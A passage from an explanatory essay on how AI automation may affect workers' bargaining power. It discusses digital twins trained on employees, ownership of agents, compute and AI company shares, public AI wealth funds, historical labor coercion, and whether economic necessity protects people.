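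Larger studies compare a model's answers with those of the person it imitates. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (2026) cites one in which models built from two-hour interviews and surveys matched people's answers to a social survey 72.8 percent of the time. The people themselves gave the same answers two weeks later 79.5 percent of the time. The closeness of these rates can overstate how well the models imitate individuals, because many survey answers are easy to guess without knowing the person. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that models often stayed close to what is typical of people in general. If most people rate their sociability near 3 out of 5, a model that answers 3 for everyone will have a low average error without distinguishing one person from another.

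Wellyanto and colleagues summarize 19 studies in which Peng and colleagues got much weaker results. Peng's models had each person's answers to more than 500 questions, but the correlation between a model's new answers and the person's was only 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect match. The models did only modestly better than one with no information about the individual.

Fine-tuning has a similar problem. In *From Retrieval to Weights*, Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues (2026) trained a rank-16 adapter for each of 150 people on web pages from their search histories. Each adapter helped the model predict its owner's unseen pages, but about 72 percent of that improvement also appeared on other people's pages. On a general knowledge test, the adapters made correct answers more likely. But when a person had answered wrongly, their adapter made the model less likely to choose the same wrong answer,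 so it had learned from what the person read but had not learned to think like them.

The base model in that study had only 0.6 billion parameters, and a larger one might do better. None of these studies tested whether a personal model helps its owner earn more or keep a job. The importer needs her model to know more about her customers than a rival's model does, but she doesn't need it to share her mistakes.

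### Training one's own replacement

Once the importer's knowledge is in a file, someone else can copy it. The risk is greatest for employees, because their employer often controls the software that records their work.

Wu and Sundararajan (2025), in *Incentives for Digital Twins*, model a worker who can train an "AI twin" that the employer provides. The employer sees the result of the work but not how hard the worker tried, so it pays a bonus for good results. Suppose making an effort costs the worker the equivalent of $100, and a good result is worth $900 more to the employer than a bad one. To make the effort worthwhile, the bonus has to be at least

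$100 / (chance of success with the worker − chance with the twin alone)

This table applies their formulas to made-up success rates:

| Training | Twin alone succeeds | Twin and worker succeed | Value the worker adds | Average pay needed | Worker's gain after effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 80% | $360 | $200 | $100 |
| Some | 50% | 85% | $315 | $243 | $143 |
| Full | 60% | 90% | $270 | $300 | Replaced |

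Training the twin helps the worker up to a point. As the twin improves, a worker could slack off and still collect the bonus fairly often, so the employer has to offer a larger bonus to make effort worthwhile. Once the twin is fully trained, the worker would cost more than the $270 they add, so the employer uses the twin alone. A worker who anticipates this stops training the twin partway, although the work would go best with a fully trained one. Wu and Sundararajan find that the training with the largest immediate benefits also carries the greatest risk that a shortsighted worker will create their own replacement.

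The result depends on the employer keeping the twin. If the worker owned it and could take it away, the employer would have only the untrained system, which succeeds 40 percent of the time. The worker and the fully trained twin would then add $450 instead of $270. This illustrates Raffel's condition that a personal model increases its owner's leverage only if nobody else can use it without the owner.

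Wang and Wong (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment*, model an economy in which AI learns from workers and displaces them if they and their employers can't agree on new terms. With US data, the model implies a threefold gain in productivity and a 23 percent loss of employment, with half of that loss occurring within five years.

Employers have already started recording how people work. In April, Meta began capturing the mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and screens of its American staff so that its AI agents could learn from real examples. Andrew Bosworth, its chief technology officer, told an employee that there was no way to opt out on a work laptop, according to Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026). More than 1,800 employees signed a petition. Meta also announced in April that it would cut about 10 percent of its workforce. Accounts conflict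 on whether Meta used the recordings to train any model.

In China, an open-source program called "colleague.skill" builds an imitation of a worker from their digital records. Within a week of its going viral, someone released "anti-distillation.skill", which rewrites a worker's documents to remove the insights and leave only correct but useless statements, while the worker keeps the real version. Caixin Global's *When Employees Leave, Their AI Clones Carry On Working* (2026) reports that the tool attracted more than four million views.

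### Rights over personal and workplace data

Employees have a weaker claim to their work records than people who run their own business, because employers usually own the documents their staff write. An accountant who fed seven years of client files into a personal model could breach their employment contract and client confidentiality. Personal AI is therefore easier to build for freelancers and small business owners than for most employees.

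Chinese law gives workers some protection. Caixin Global reports that employment contracts don't automatically let a company use a worker's personal information in AI forever. Imitating a recognizable voice or style may violate personality rights, and employers may process personal data only when necessary for managing staff. But workers have to discover the violation and then prove that the company trained a model on their data, which is extremely difficult. Li Yao, a former video editor, found that her old employer was using a clone of her voice in advertisements. She spends her evenings finding and reporting these ads, but new ones soon replace the ones that are removed.

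Some experts quoted by Caixin Global want "data dividends", which would give workers a share of the value that AI creates from their skills. Wu and Sundararajan suggest that workers could own part of the resulting intellectual property, but acknowledge that each person's contribution would be hard to determine.

Workers could also bargain before they hand anything over. Nordqvist's *Why training an AI replacement can create a dilemma for workers* (2026) summarizes an October working paper by Joshua Gans and Peter Landry on employers who need workers' help to train the systems that will end those workers' jobs. The terms these employers offer can affect how fast and how cheaply they automate. The Straits Times' *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* (2026) suggests that workers may have power here because so much of the knowledge that workplace AI needs is still in their heads.

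This works only if the employer can't get the knowledge elsewhere. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that start-ups now pay professionals to teach their jobs to AI models. If 10,000 accountants know how to value a family business and 50 of them sell that knowledge, the other 9,950 gain little by withholding it. They would have to refuse together, which is hard to organize because they work for different firms and many have never met.

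Keeping a personal model secret doesn't fully protect someone who sells its services, either. An enclave can hide the importer's adapter, but customers still see its answers. A competitor could buy thousands of recommendations and train another model to imitate them. A contract could forbid this, but she would have as much trouble proving a breach as Li Yao's fellow workers have proving what their employers did with their data.

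### Will private knowledge keep its value?

General models are likely to affect different kinds of private knowledge differently. Thousands of sommeliers know much of what the importer knows about which wines suit a seafood restaurant, so a model that has learned from them could match or surpass her judgment, even though it may feel personal to her. But a more intelligent model can't work out that a certain grower is about to sell his vineyard if nobody has written it down, and better AI may make that fact more valuable by finding more ways to use it.

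Such facts go out of date, which helps the importer. A copy of her model would show which restaurants paid late last year, but only someone who still talks to their owners would know which are in trouble now. She has the most leverage if growers and restaurants keep telling her things they wouldn't tell a machine or a stranger. If they become as willing to talk to her rival's agents, or if software starts recording their stock and payments, the rival can collect the same information without her.

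Drago and Laine's idea therefore seems most promising for people with their own clients and a steady supply of information that others can't get. Many employees have neither. A payroll clerk may know a few useful things about the company's odd pension rules, but the employer owns the records and could have the clerk explain the rules once.

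## Owning AI labor instead of selling one's own

A payroll clerk with little private knowledge could still live comfortably in an automated economy if she owned some of the AI that did the work. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine suggest tying each AI agent to one person and having the state tax that person's income instead of the agent's activities.

An agent is only one of the things people could own:

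| What a person owns | Who controls it | What produces the income | What can take it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent | The owner, or partly the supplier if the owner rents the model | Customers who pay for the agent's work | Cheaper rivals, or a supplier that closes the account |
| Computing power, or a tradable allotment of it | Whoever runs the chips | Rent from people who need computing | Better chips, a glut of chips, or new rules for the allotment |
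| Shares in AI companies | The directors and those who elect them | Dividends, or a rise in the share price | Losses, competition, or a government that seizes the shares |
| A claim on a public fund | The government or the fund's managers | The fund's dividends and share sales | Falling share prices, or a legislature that wants the money for something else |

### What an owned agent earns

Suppose the clerk loses her job and sets up an agent that does payroll for 40 restaurants at $150 a month each. Running it costs $1,500 a month, including $1,200 for computing, so she makes $4,500 a month.

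But anyone can rent the same agent. The first rival charges $140, the next $120, and the price keeps falling until it is barely above the running cost of $37.50 per restaurant. If the price settles at $40 and she keeps all her customers, she makes $100 a month, which is roughly fair pay for the hour or two she spends answering questions.

| Per month | Before rivals enter | After rivals enter | After computing doubles in price |
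|---|---|---|---|
| Price per restaurant | $150 | $40 | $70 |
| Revenue from 40 restaurants | $6,000 | $1,600 | $2,800 |
| Computing | $1,200 | $1,200 | $2,400 |
| Other costs | $300 | $300 | $300 |
| Profit | $4,500 | $100 | $100 |

In the last column, so many people run agents that computing becomes scarce. Every rival's costs rise, so they all charge more. The restaurants pay an extra $1,200 a month, all of which goes to whoever owns the chips. The same limit that Restrepo finds for wages applies to the clerk, because nobody will pay her much more than the cost of the computing.

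Most of the profit therefore goes to people who own something that rivals can't easily copy:

- The owner of chips, or of land with a large power connection, can charge more when demand for computing grows faster than supply.
- Someone with data that others lack, such as the wine importer, can offer a service that rivals can't match.
- Loyal customers may pay more than the going rate. If ten of the restaurants trusted the clerk enough to pay $120, she would make $825 a month from those ten alone.
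- Legal permission can keep rivals out. A New York taxi medallion, the license to pick up passengers on the street, could once sell for more than $1 million. A few years after ride-hailing apps arrived, some sold for less than $200,000.

A government could try to make agents profitable by giving each adult a license for one agent and forbidding companies to run their own. Companies might then rent agents abroad, much as passengers switched from licensed taxis to Uber. Customers would also pay more for everything that agents do.

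Owning part of a company that builds AI doesn't guarantee a large share of the gains. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on inequality after full automation, Trammell and Patel note that most of the growth from railroads went to people who bought and sold goods, not to railroad owners or engineers. They add that developers of a new technology usually keep more of its gains than an average firm does. Still, someone who wanted to live on AI's profits would be safer owning small stakes in many companies than a large stake in one AI developer.

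### Computing power

Owning chips would let the clerk collect the rent herself, but chips lose value quickly. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate of 30 percent a year for graphics chips. If she buys $30,000 worth and rents them out for $14,400 a year, electricity costs her $2,400 and the chips lose $9,000 in value, leaving $3,000, a return of 10 percent. If other people buy chips too and rents fall by a quarter, she loses $600.

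A government could instead give everyone an allotment of computing time, an idea known as "universal basic compute". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested in 2024 that people might receive a share of a future model's computing power, which they could use, resell or donate. OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper makes a weaker proposal. According to The Decoder, it treats access to AI as fundamental to taking part in the economy, like literacy or electricity. Access alone would let people use AI, but it wouldn't give them computing power to resell.

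An allotment of 100 hours of computing time a month would be worth $200 if computing time sold for $2 an hour, and $100 if a glut of chips cut the price to $1. Cheap computing would also make many other things cheaper, so the holder might not be worse off. But taxpayers or AI companies would have to keep buying new chips to supply the allotments.

People short of money might also sell their future allotments. In 1992 Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and many sold theirs for very little. Drago and Laine cite how quickly oligarchs acquired Russia's resources in those years as a warning against sudden transitions. A government could keep people from selling their future allotments by letting them sell only the current month's computing time. Trammell and Patel consider a similar rule for wealth in general, a limit on how fast people can spend it, because after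 full automation a family that spent everything would have almost no way to recover.

### Who owns capital now

Most people would start with very little. Trammell and Patel report that the richest 1% of American households held 54% of all household-owned public stock in 2023. The next 9% held about 39%, the next 40% about 6%, and the poorer half about 1%.

About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The poorer half of the population holds roughly half its wealth in real estate, mostly homes. Trammell and Patel don't expect automation to raise the value of a cheap house much, since the house doesn't help build computers or run robots.

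Their essay discusses the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that wealth tends to concentrate over generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past because machines and workers were complements, so when the rich accumulated capital, returns fell and wages rose, which limited inequality. Once machines can do all the work, returns needn't fall, and hardly any income goes to wages.

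Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. Trammell and Patel think full automation could raise the income figure to around 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest income figure recorded in any country was 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

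Differences in saving and returns would widen the gap further. Suppose one family has $1 million, earns 8 percent a year and reinvests all of it, while another has $10,000, earns 5 percent and reinvests half. The first family starts out 100 times richer and is about 480 times richer after 30 years. Small investors may well earn less because they usually can't buy shares in private companies, which have grown from 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 to 19 percent.

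Trammell and Patel conclude that a steep, progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme. They consider it hopeless to try to keep labor a bottleneck permanently by steering technology, though Drago and Laine only want to do so for a while. The tax would be hard for one country to enforce alone. If an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one raises its tax, she can send all her new investment to the other. If capital returns 5 percent a year, the other country will hold twice as much of her capital as the first in about a decade. If it returns 100 percent, as it might in an economy of robot factories, this will take less than a year.

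Their critics question the premises more than the arithmetic. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) separates the claim that labor's share of income will go to zero from the claim that only a global capital tax could then contain inequality. Albrecht lists several issues the debate conflates, including how fast equipment wears out. Much of capital's income, like the rent from the clerk's chips, could go toward replacing worn-out machines. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, complains that economic arguments about AI often rest on unstated and possibly absurd assumptions.

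A reader commenting on Trammell and Patel's essay expects AI systems to end up owning most capital, because new kinds of capital would appear quickly and people would be worse than AI systems at choosing which to buy. Drago and Laine's proposed ban on ownership by AI systems would keep legal title with people, but it wouldn't help them judge whether an AI adviser was investing well.

### Public wealth funds

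Giving everyone a stake in productive assets is sometimes called "universal basic capital", and a public fund is one way to do it. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes a fund that would invest in AI companies and in firms that adopt AI. According to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, the fund could pay its returns directly to citizens, including those with no investments of their own. OpenAI's paper describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory" and doesn't specify the fund's size or who would run it.

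More specific proposals followed within months:

- In June, President Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported that OpenAI would donate shares under one plan and that Anthropic was staying out.
- Altman floated the idea that leading AI companies should each give 5 percent of their equity to a US fund, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, a stake.
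- Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would take 50 percent of the stock of AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, as Fortune (2026) reported.
- In Britain, the member of Parliament Liam Byrne called for a National AI Dividend Fund that would help pay for AI infrastructure and share the returns. He made the case in August, in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026).

According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a 5 percent dividend on the bill's $7 trillion fund would be $350 billion a year, or a little over $1,000 for each American. But other shareholders would expect the same dividend, so the AI companies would have to pay out about $700 billion in total. Some of them lose money, and The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?*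 (2026) forecasts that Anthropic will burn billions of dollars in its first years as a public company. The fund could sell shares to make the payments, but it would then own less each year.

If Altman's 5 percent came from the same companies and paid the same dividend, each American would get about $100 a year. Neither plan comes close to replacing wages. Paying $30,000 to each of about 265 million American adults would cost roughly $8 trillion a year. At a 5 percent dividend, the fund would need to hold about $160 trillion, more than eleven times the combined value of the companies in Sanders's estimate. The companies might become that valuable if AI did most of the world's work, and then it would matter a great deal whether the public got its shares before or after the price rose.

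Tilo (2026), in *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses*, reports that most Americans want AI companies to hand over half their stock. But a public stake doesn't guarantee anyone a payment. The US government already owns shares in some private companies, and according to Fortune (2026), the income goes back to the government with no specified use. Even an established dividend can shrink. Alaska has paid its residents a share of its oil fund's earnings since 1982, but in 2016 the governor cut the payment roughly in half to help close a budget deficit.

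A fund could also make the government reluctant to regulate AI companies. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the companies may be offering stakes partly to protect themselves from regulation. A fine or safety rule that lowered their profits would also lower the government's income. This would put the government in the position of an oil state, which Drago and Laine want to avoid. A law that sent the dividends directly to citizens would reduce this problem, but voters might then oppose safety rules that cut their payments.

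National funds would do little for people in other countries. A garment worker in Bangladesh who lost her job to robots would get nothing from an American fund. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to slow or end poor countries' catch-up with rich ones, because poor countries' main resource is underused labor.

### Income without control at Anthropic

The shares that Anthropic began selling to the public in November 2026 separate income from control almost completely. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes five classes of stock in the company's October filing. These four matter most:

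| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote, shared among all holders |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T (one share) | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects a majority of the board |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners | Yes | None on general matters |

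At Anthropic, the founders' single share outvotes all Class A shares combined. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the general vote elects only three of the seven directors. The other four are elected by a trust, whose existing trustees choose new ones. Anthropic warns in its filing that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

There are exceptions. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, their share is split in the same proportions as the public's votes. The share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds it.

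Owning a large stake in Anthropic doesn't give an investor control either. Amazon owns about 14.6 percent of the company and Google about 13.4 percent, and neither can vote on general matters. Someone who bought $10,000 of stock at the offer price of $83 got 120 votes, but these will almost never change an outcome. The arrangement has the advantage of keeping Amazon and Google from running the company. It is an extreme case of a common practice, since 41 percent of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

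Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) also commits 5 percent of the company's shares to a public-benefit fund, which might make large donations or pay specific groups of people directly. The board may add 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a baseline. At the November 20 closing price of $88.91, the fund's 846.8 million shares were worth about $75 billion, or roughly $220 per American.

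But Anthropic wholly owns the fund, so the people it helps would receive gifts instead of owning anything. The fund's recipients and governance were still undecided in late October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026).

### What an owner can withhold

Dockworkers can stop containers from being unloaded by going on strike, but a shareholder who sells in protest doesn't stop the company from operating, because someone else buys the share. Anthropic's price moved up and down on November 20, but Zinner points out that those trades were between investors and didn't change how much money the company had raised. Investors can refuse to buy new shares, which hurts a company that needs cash, but a profitable automated company might not need to raise money.

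Some of Anthropic's shareholders have leverage because of what they supply. Google and AMD provide chips or computing capacity, and their financing agreements set conditions for when Anthropic can draw money. Zinner notes that such contracts give suppliers rights that their shares don't, though this doesn't show that any supplier has used those rights to pressure Anthropic.

Owners also rely on other people to recognize what they own. A nurse keeps her skill wherever she goes, but a share is an entry in a register and has value only while companies and courts honor it. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Russia still owned the money but couldn't spend it, and an ordinary shareholder has far less power to resist.

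Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions* reports that the technology writer Ben Thompson, replying to Trammell and Patel, finds it contradictory to assume that AI will do everything while property law stays stable. This is a serious objection to living on shares, because whoever controls machines that can run the economy and the army may see little reason to keep paying dividends to people who contribute nothing. But property law might survive for a long time if power stays divided, because rival companies and governments would still want courts to protect them from each other.

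Trammell and Patel think people could keep political power without being needed for production. They write that real power can also come from the ability to cause enough destruction, which many people may still have after automation. The reader who expects AI to own most capital replies that biological weapons threaten people much more than they threaten a state run by machines. A government that feared such weapons might also decide that a large, free population was a danger. Trammell and Patel want to redistribute capital itself, not only the income from it, because they think wide ownership would help spread power.

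Owning AI labor can protect people's income, but it does much less to keep them economically necessary. An automated company would produce just as much if all its shareholders went on vacation for a year. The main exception is an agent that depends on its owner's judgment, but the owner stays necessary only until the agent can work without that judgment.

Independence is a more realistic aim. A person with $2,000 a month from investments can turn down a bad job, move to another city or spend the spring working on a political campaign. That person would be less free if all the money came from one public fund, since whoever runs the fund could threaten to stop the payments. Someone with a computer at home, shares in many companies and a public dividend would be much harder to pressure.

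Most people would have to buy such assets out of their wages, so they need to start while they still earn them. A worker who saved $200 a month for ten years and earned 5 percent a year would have about $31,000, which would yield about $130 a month at the same rate. Returns could be much higher if AI speeds up growth, but the worker might lose those wages before the ten years are up.

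## Whether economic necessity is the right thing to preserve

Someone with enough dividends can live comfortably even if nobody needs their work. So why try to keep people economically essential, instead of making sure they have money and votes? Drago and Laine's answer comes down to an argument like this:

1. Governments and companies look after people mainly because they need them.
2. Laws, votes and customs protect people too, but those in power can change or ignore them.
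3. Nobody can abolish an economy's need for workers by signing a decree.
4. So people are safest while production depends on them.

*The Intelligence Curse* supports the first step with an example from ancient warfare, taken from MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots, the only people with bronze weapons, dominated the battlefield. Once smiths could work iron, rulers could arm a large part of the population. Massed infantry replaced the charioteers, power spread, and economic inequality fell.

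The example fits the argument, but iron gave ordinary men weapons as well as making them useful to their rulers. People who were useful but unarmed often fared much worse.

### Essential people with little power

The plantations of the American South could not have produced cotton without enslaved workers. Because the work was so valuable, slaveholders had a reason to use violence to keep the workers from leaving, and they did so instead of making concessions.

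The economist Evsey Domar thought this was part of a pattern in which scarce labor tempts landowners to take away workers' freedom. He drew the idea from Russian history in *The Causes of Slavery* (1969) and published it in a journal as *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970).

Suppose land is free and a family can grow 20 sacks of grain a year on its own farm. A landowner who wants to hire the family has to offer at least 20 sacks, which is all it would grow for him, so he can't live off his estate. If the government forbids the family to move, the landowner can give the family 8 sacks to live on and keep the other 12. In the simplest version of Domar's model, a country can have any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work, but not all three.

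Russian peasants were free before 1550 and were serfs by 1650. In between, the state fought long wars and needed more soldiers than its taxes could support, so it gave soldiers land to support themselves. Meanwhile, peasants were leaving for better soil along the Volga, which Russia had just conquered. Landowners competed for the peasants who stayed, until the government took away the peasants' right to move.

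Domar acknowledged the idea's limits. Scarcity gives landowners a motive, but the government decides whether to help them. Land was also plentiful in the American North, yet most people there worked family farms. And he couldn't explain why serfdom didn't return to western Europe after the Black Death, when labor suddenly became scarce.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011) offer an explanation in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*. In their model, an employer decides how much to spend on "guns", their term for means of coercion such as guards, confiscated identity papers and friendly courts. A worker who refuses the employer's terms gets the value of their best alternative, minus the harm the employer can do to them as they leave. A worker who accepts chooses how hard to work, and the employer pays a reward if the work succeeds. Coercion lets the employer pay smaller rewards. This saves the most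 when the employer wants a lot of effort, because harder work succeeds more often and the employer has to pay the reward more often.

So employers coerce more when the work is valuable, and less when workers have somewhere better to go. Scarcity raises both the value of the work and the value of the alternatives, and the result depends on which rises more. These numbers are made up to show the two cases:

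| | Value of a worker's output | Worker's best alternative | Difference | Coercion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the plague | 10 | 6 | 4 | |
| After, with towns that welcome runaways | 13 | 11 | 2 | Falls |
| After, with few towns and rising grain exports | 14 | 7 | 7 | Rises |

*Exogenous Loss of Labor* (Rogowski, 2023) estimates that Europe's population fell by about two-thirds between 1348 and 1420. English landlords obtained a law to hold wages down, but a landlord with empty fields gained by quietly paying more, and peasants left those who wouldn't. England had around 2 million serfs in 1300, 1 million in 1400 and a few thousand in 1500. East of the Elbe, lords imposed or tightened serfdom, mostly after 1500. Acemoglu and Wolitzky point out that towns there were fewer and weaker, and that western Europe was buying a lot of eastern grain. Other historians put more weight on how well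 each side could organize, or on how much rulers depended on their nobles.

Two studies of eastern and central Europe tested the effect of scarcity more directly. In Estonia, a plague from 1710 to 1712 cut the population by 57 percent. Some manors lost everyone and others nobody, and the losses look almost random within each county. In *Contagious coercion*, Raster (2023) collected the contracts that recorded how many days serfs had to work for their lord. In 1732 they owed an average of about 27 worker-days a week for every *haken* (around six hectares of land), and a typical household farmed a quarter to half of a haken. Lords demanded about 2 more worker-days where the population loss was one standard deviation larger, or about 5 more when Raster used recorded plague deaths to isolate the effect. The increase was larger where serfs had fewer alternatives.

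In *Was Domar Right?*, Klein and Ogilvie also found that among 11,349 Bohemian villages in 1757, those with more land per worker had more coercion, though the effect weakened as land became more plentiful.

Augmentation alone may not protect people. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, a coerced worker is worse off with a more productive employer, because that employer has more to gain from coercion. Suppose a migrant nurse will lose her visa if she leaves her hospital, and an AI tool lets her treat twice as many patients. The hospital now needs her more, so it has more reason to withhold her passport. A license that other hospitals accept or six months' savings would help her more than the tool does.

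Being essential therefore gives people leverage only if they can leave or refuse. Fully replacing human workers would at least remove this motive for forced labor. Domar observed that when workers become plentiful enough, owning them is pointless because a free worker costs hardly more than a slave, so they become free, "provided they stay poor".

### Whether need is harder to reverse than law

History has many examples of promises that failed. When crusaders conquered Estonia in the thirteenth century, Estonians made agreements that let them keep their land and move freely. They lost both rights over the next two centuries. The lords broke these promises even though they needed Estonian labor the whole time.

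Engineers can make factories run without workers. A government cannot achieve this by decree, but one that is tired of strikes can pay engineers to do it sooner. A worker's place in production may not survive the next change in technology, so it may be less durable than a right to vote, which can outlast many such changes.

Relying on policy to keep people essential also seems circular. Automation taxes and staffing rules are laws, so if people can't trust a future government to keep paying their pensions, they can't trust it to keep a tax on robots. Drago and Laine could reply that tools are different, because once an industry has grown up around machines that need skilled operators, no single vote can undo it. This is a good reply as long as those machines are competitive. It is a reason to prefer changing which products developers build over passing rules to protect jobs.

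### People who don't work

Children, pensioners and people too ill or disabled to work have legal rights in many countries, and often get schooling, medical care or an income. This suggests that governments don't look after only the people whose work they need.

The usual reply is that people who don't work get their protection from the workers they live among. Children will work later, and their parents want good schools for them now. Pensioners used to work, and today's workers expect to grow old. A government that stopped caring for disabled people would anger their relatives, who can vote and go on strike. On this view, people who don't work would lose this protection if nobody's work mattered.

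The other explanation is that votes, laws and moral beliefs protect people independently of their economic value. The two explanations are hard to separate because most rich democracies also need their workers, but there is some relevant evidence.

American states gave women the vote at different dates up to 1920. In a 2008 paper, the economist Grant Miller reported that public health spending rose soon after states did this, and child mortality fell by 8 to 15 percent. The economic value of a child hadn't suddenly changed, so the votes themselves must have mattered. But most of these women belonged to families whose work the country needed, so the result can't show whether votes would be as effective in a fully automated economy.

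Qatar doesn't depend on its citizens' work. Migrants do nearly all of it, yet citizens get most of the benefits, which is the opposite of what the argument from necessity predicts. Kuwait is similar, but it also had an elected parliament with real influence. In May 2024 the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Citizens kept their benefits but had little economic leverage to get their parliament back. One country can't show that more leverage would have protected the parliament, especially since governments that depend on taxpayers have closed parliaments too.

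When a mine closes, the town's workers become much less valuable economically, but its residents keep the same votes. One could check whether the town's schools and clinics then deteriorate by more than the lost tax revenue explains. One could also compare severely disabled people with and without working relatives. If those without fared just as well under the same laws, protection borrowed from working relatives would be a poor explanation for how disabled people are treated.

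Eibl and Hertog explain Oman's case by arguing that rulers do what they think will keep them in power. This may also apply to Qatar, whose rulers have more to fear from discontented citizens than from migrants they can deport. If so, people could lose their economic value and still have some leverage, at least until machines can do the work of police and soldiers.

### What it costs to keep people essential

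Suppose 10 million people each earn $50,000 a year doing work that machines could do for $5,000 per worker. Keeping them in those jobs costs society an extra $450 billion a year. If society used the machines instead and gave the savings to the former workers, each would have $45,000 a year and no job. Many would happily accept that offer, but they would give up $5,000 a year and the ability to apply pressure by refusing to work if the payments stopped.

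The loss also grows with time. If automation would raise economic growth from 2 to 5 percent a year, an economy that delayed it for ten years would end up about a quarter smaller than it could have been, and some of the missing output would be medicines.

Work also kills nearly 3 million people a year through accidents and disease, according to an estimate by the International Labour Organization. The last jobs left for people may be unpleasant too. In a building cleaned by robots, for example, people might spend their days pulling stuck machines out from under the furniture.

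The philosopher John Danaher argues in *Automation and Utopia* (2019) that we should welcome the end of most paid work. He thinks work is bad for most people and getting worse, because employers have too much control over their staff, jobs are insecure, the rewards are unfairly shared, and work spills over into the rest of life. He doesn't welcome every kind of automation, because he worries that people who leave all their decisions to machines will become passive. He considers merging with technology to keep up with machines, but prefers a future in which people pursue games, crafts and other activities for their own sake. Danaher writes much more about how people could flourish without work than about why anyone would keep paying to support them.

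Defenders of work reply that a job provides more than money. *The Goods of Work (Other Than Money!)* (2016), by the philosophers Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog, lists four other benefits, which are becoming excellent at something, contributing to society, belonging to a community and winning recognition. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. The villagers had far more free time but borrowed only about half as many library books as before, and many of the men could hardly say how they had spent the day. They were also very poor, so the study can't show how they would have lived without jobs but with a comfortable income.

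Most of the goods on Gheaus and Herzog's list don't require anyone to be economically essential. People still devote their lives to chess, although a phone can beat them. Contribution is harder to separate from being essential. A doctor who knows that a machine would have treated the patient just as well may find it difficult to feel useful, and pretending that the machine is worse won't help for long.

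A society that ties respect to usefulness also treats some people badly now. If people deserve protection because production needs them, a man paralyzed since birth deserves less of it than a plumber. Drago and Laine predict how the powerful behave, not who deserves protection, and someone can accept their prediction while believing that everyone has equal worth. But a campaign that spent twenty years telling governments to value people for their output might make it harder to defend those who produce nothing.

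### Securing political power or income directly

If the aim is to keep ordinary people from losing power, a government could protect that power directly. *The Intelligence Curse* includes several ideas for this. AI "digital advocates" could give lawmakers a much more detailed picture of what citizens want than a poll can. Other systems could track which companies lobbied for a bill and what changes they wanted. An AI auditor could inspect secret records and report only whether an agency had obeyed the law.

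Greenblatt (2025), in *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse"*, would put most of the effort into giving everyone an AI representative that is loyal to them and about as capable as anyone else's. It might warn a shareholder that a company's directors had stopped answering to its owners, or tell voters that an election no longer decided anything. To allow this, Greenblatt would require AI companies to let outside firms retrain their models, with safeguards against their use in making weapons. People could then choose whose version to trust.

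One reader objected that an AI representative can't bargain for someone who has nothing to offer, such as a laborer with no savings who has been replaced by robots. The same reader thought that weak representatives would lose to the lawyers of large companies, and that strong ones would arrive only after people had lost their power. Another replied that the powerful compete with each other, and that some parties, companies and agencies would gain by siding with the public.

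Greenblatt's proposal works best if people use it early, while they still have votes, wages and savings to defend. People's political power also depends partly on their being needed. Election results stand because clerks count the votes, and because soldiers and police may refuse to help a president who ignores the count. If machines did those jobs, a president would need the cooperation of far fewer people. Keeping people in the army, the police and the courts might therefore protect the public more than keeping millions of them in office jobs.

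Redistribution is the other alternative. Besides a public wealth fund, Drago and Laine suggest a constitutional duty to meet everyone's basic needs. Redistribution would become easier to afford as the economy grew. Paying every American adult $30,000 a year would take about a quarter of today's national output, but only a little over 1 percent if output grew twentyfold. A government would then need very little goodwill to keep everyone comfortable.

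Drago and Laine doubt that wealth would make people safe, because greed and rivalry have no natural limit. Tensions between countries have risen in recent years even though the world has never been richer. Drago and Laine also warn that a country that taxed AI heavily to pay its citizens could fall behind one that spent the money on more AI. If they are right, a government in an arms race might consider even 1 percent a lot.

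Each approach has a weakness that another can cover. Money gives people time for politics, but whoever sends it can stop. Votes can keep the money coming if officials respect them. People whose work is needed can force officials to respect votes by stopping production, but their work may not always be needed. This suggests that it is unwise to rely on only one approach, and that economic necessity is most valuable as a way to secure money and votes.

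### Buying time

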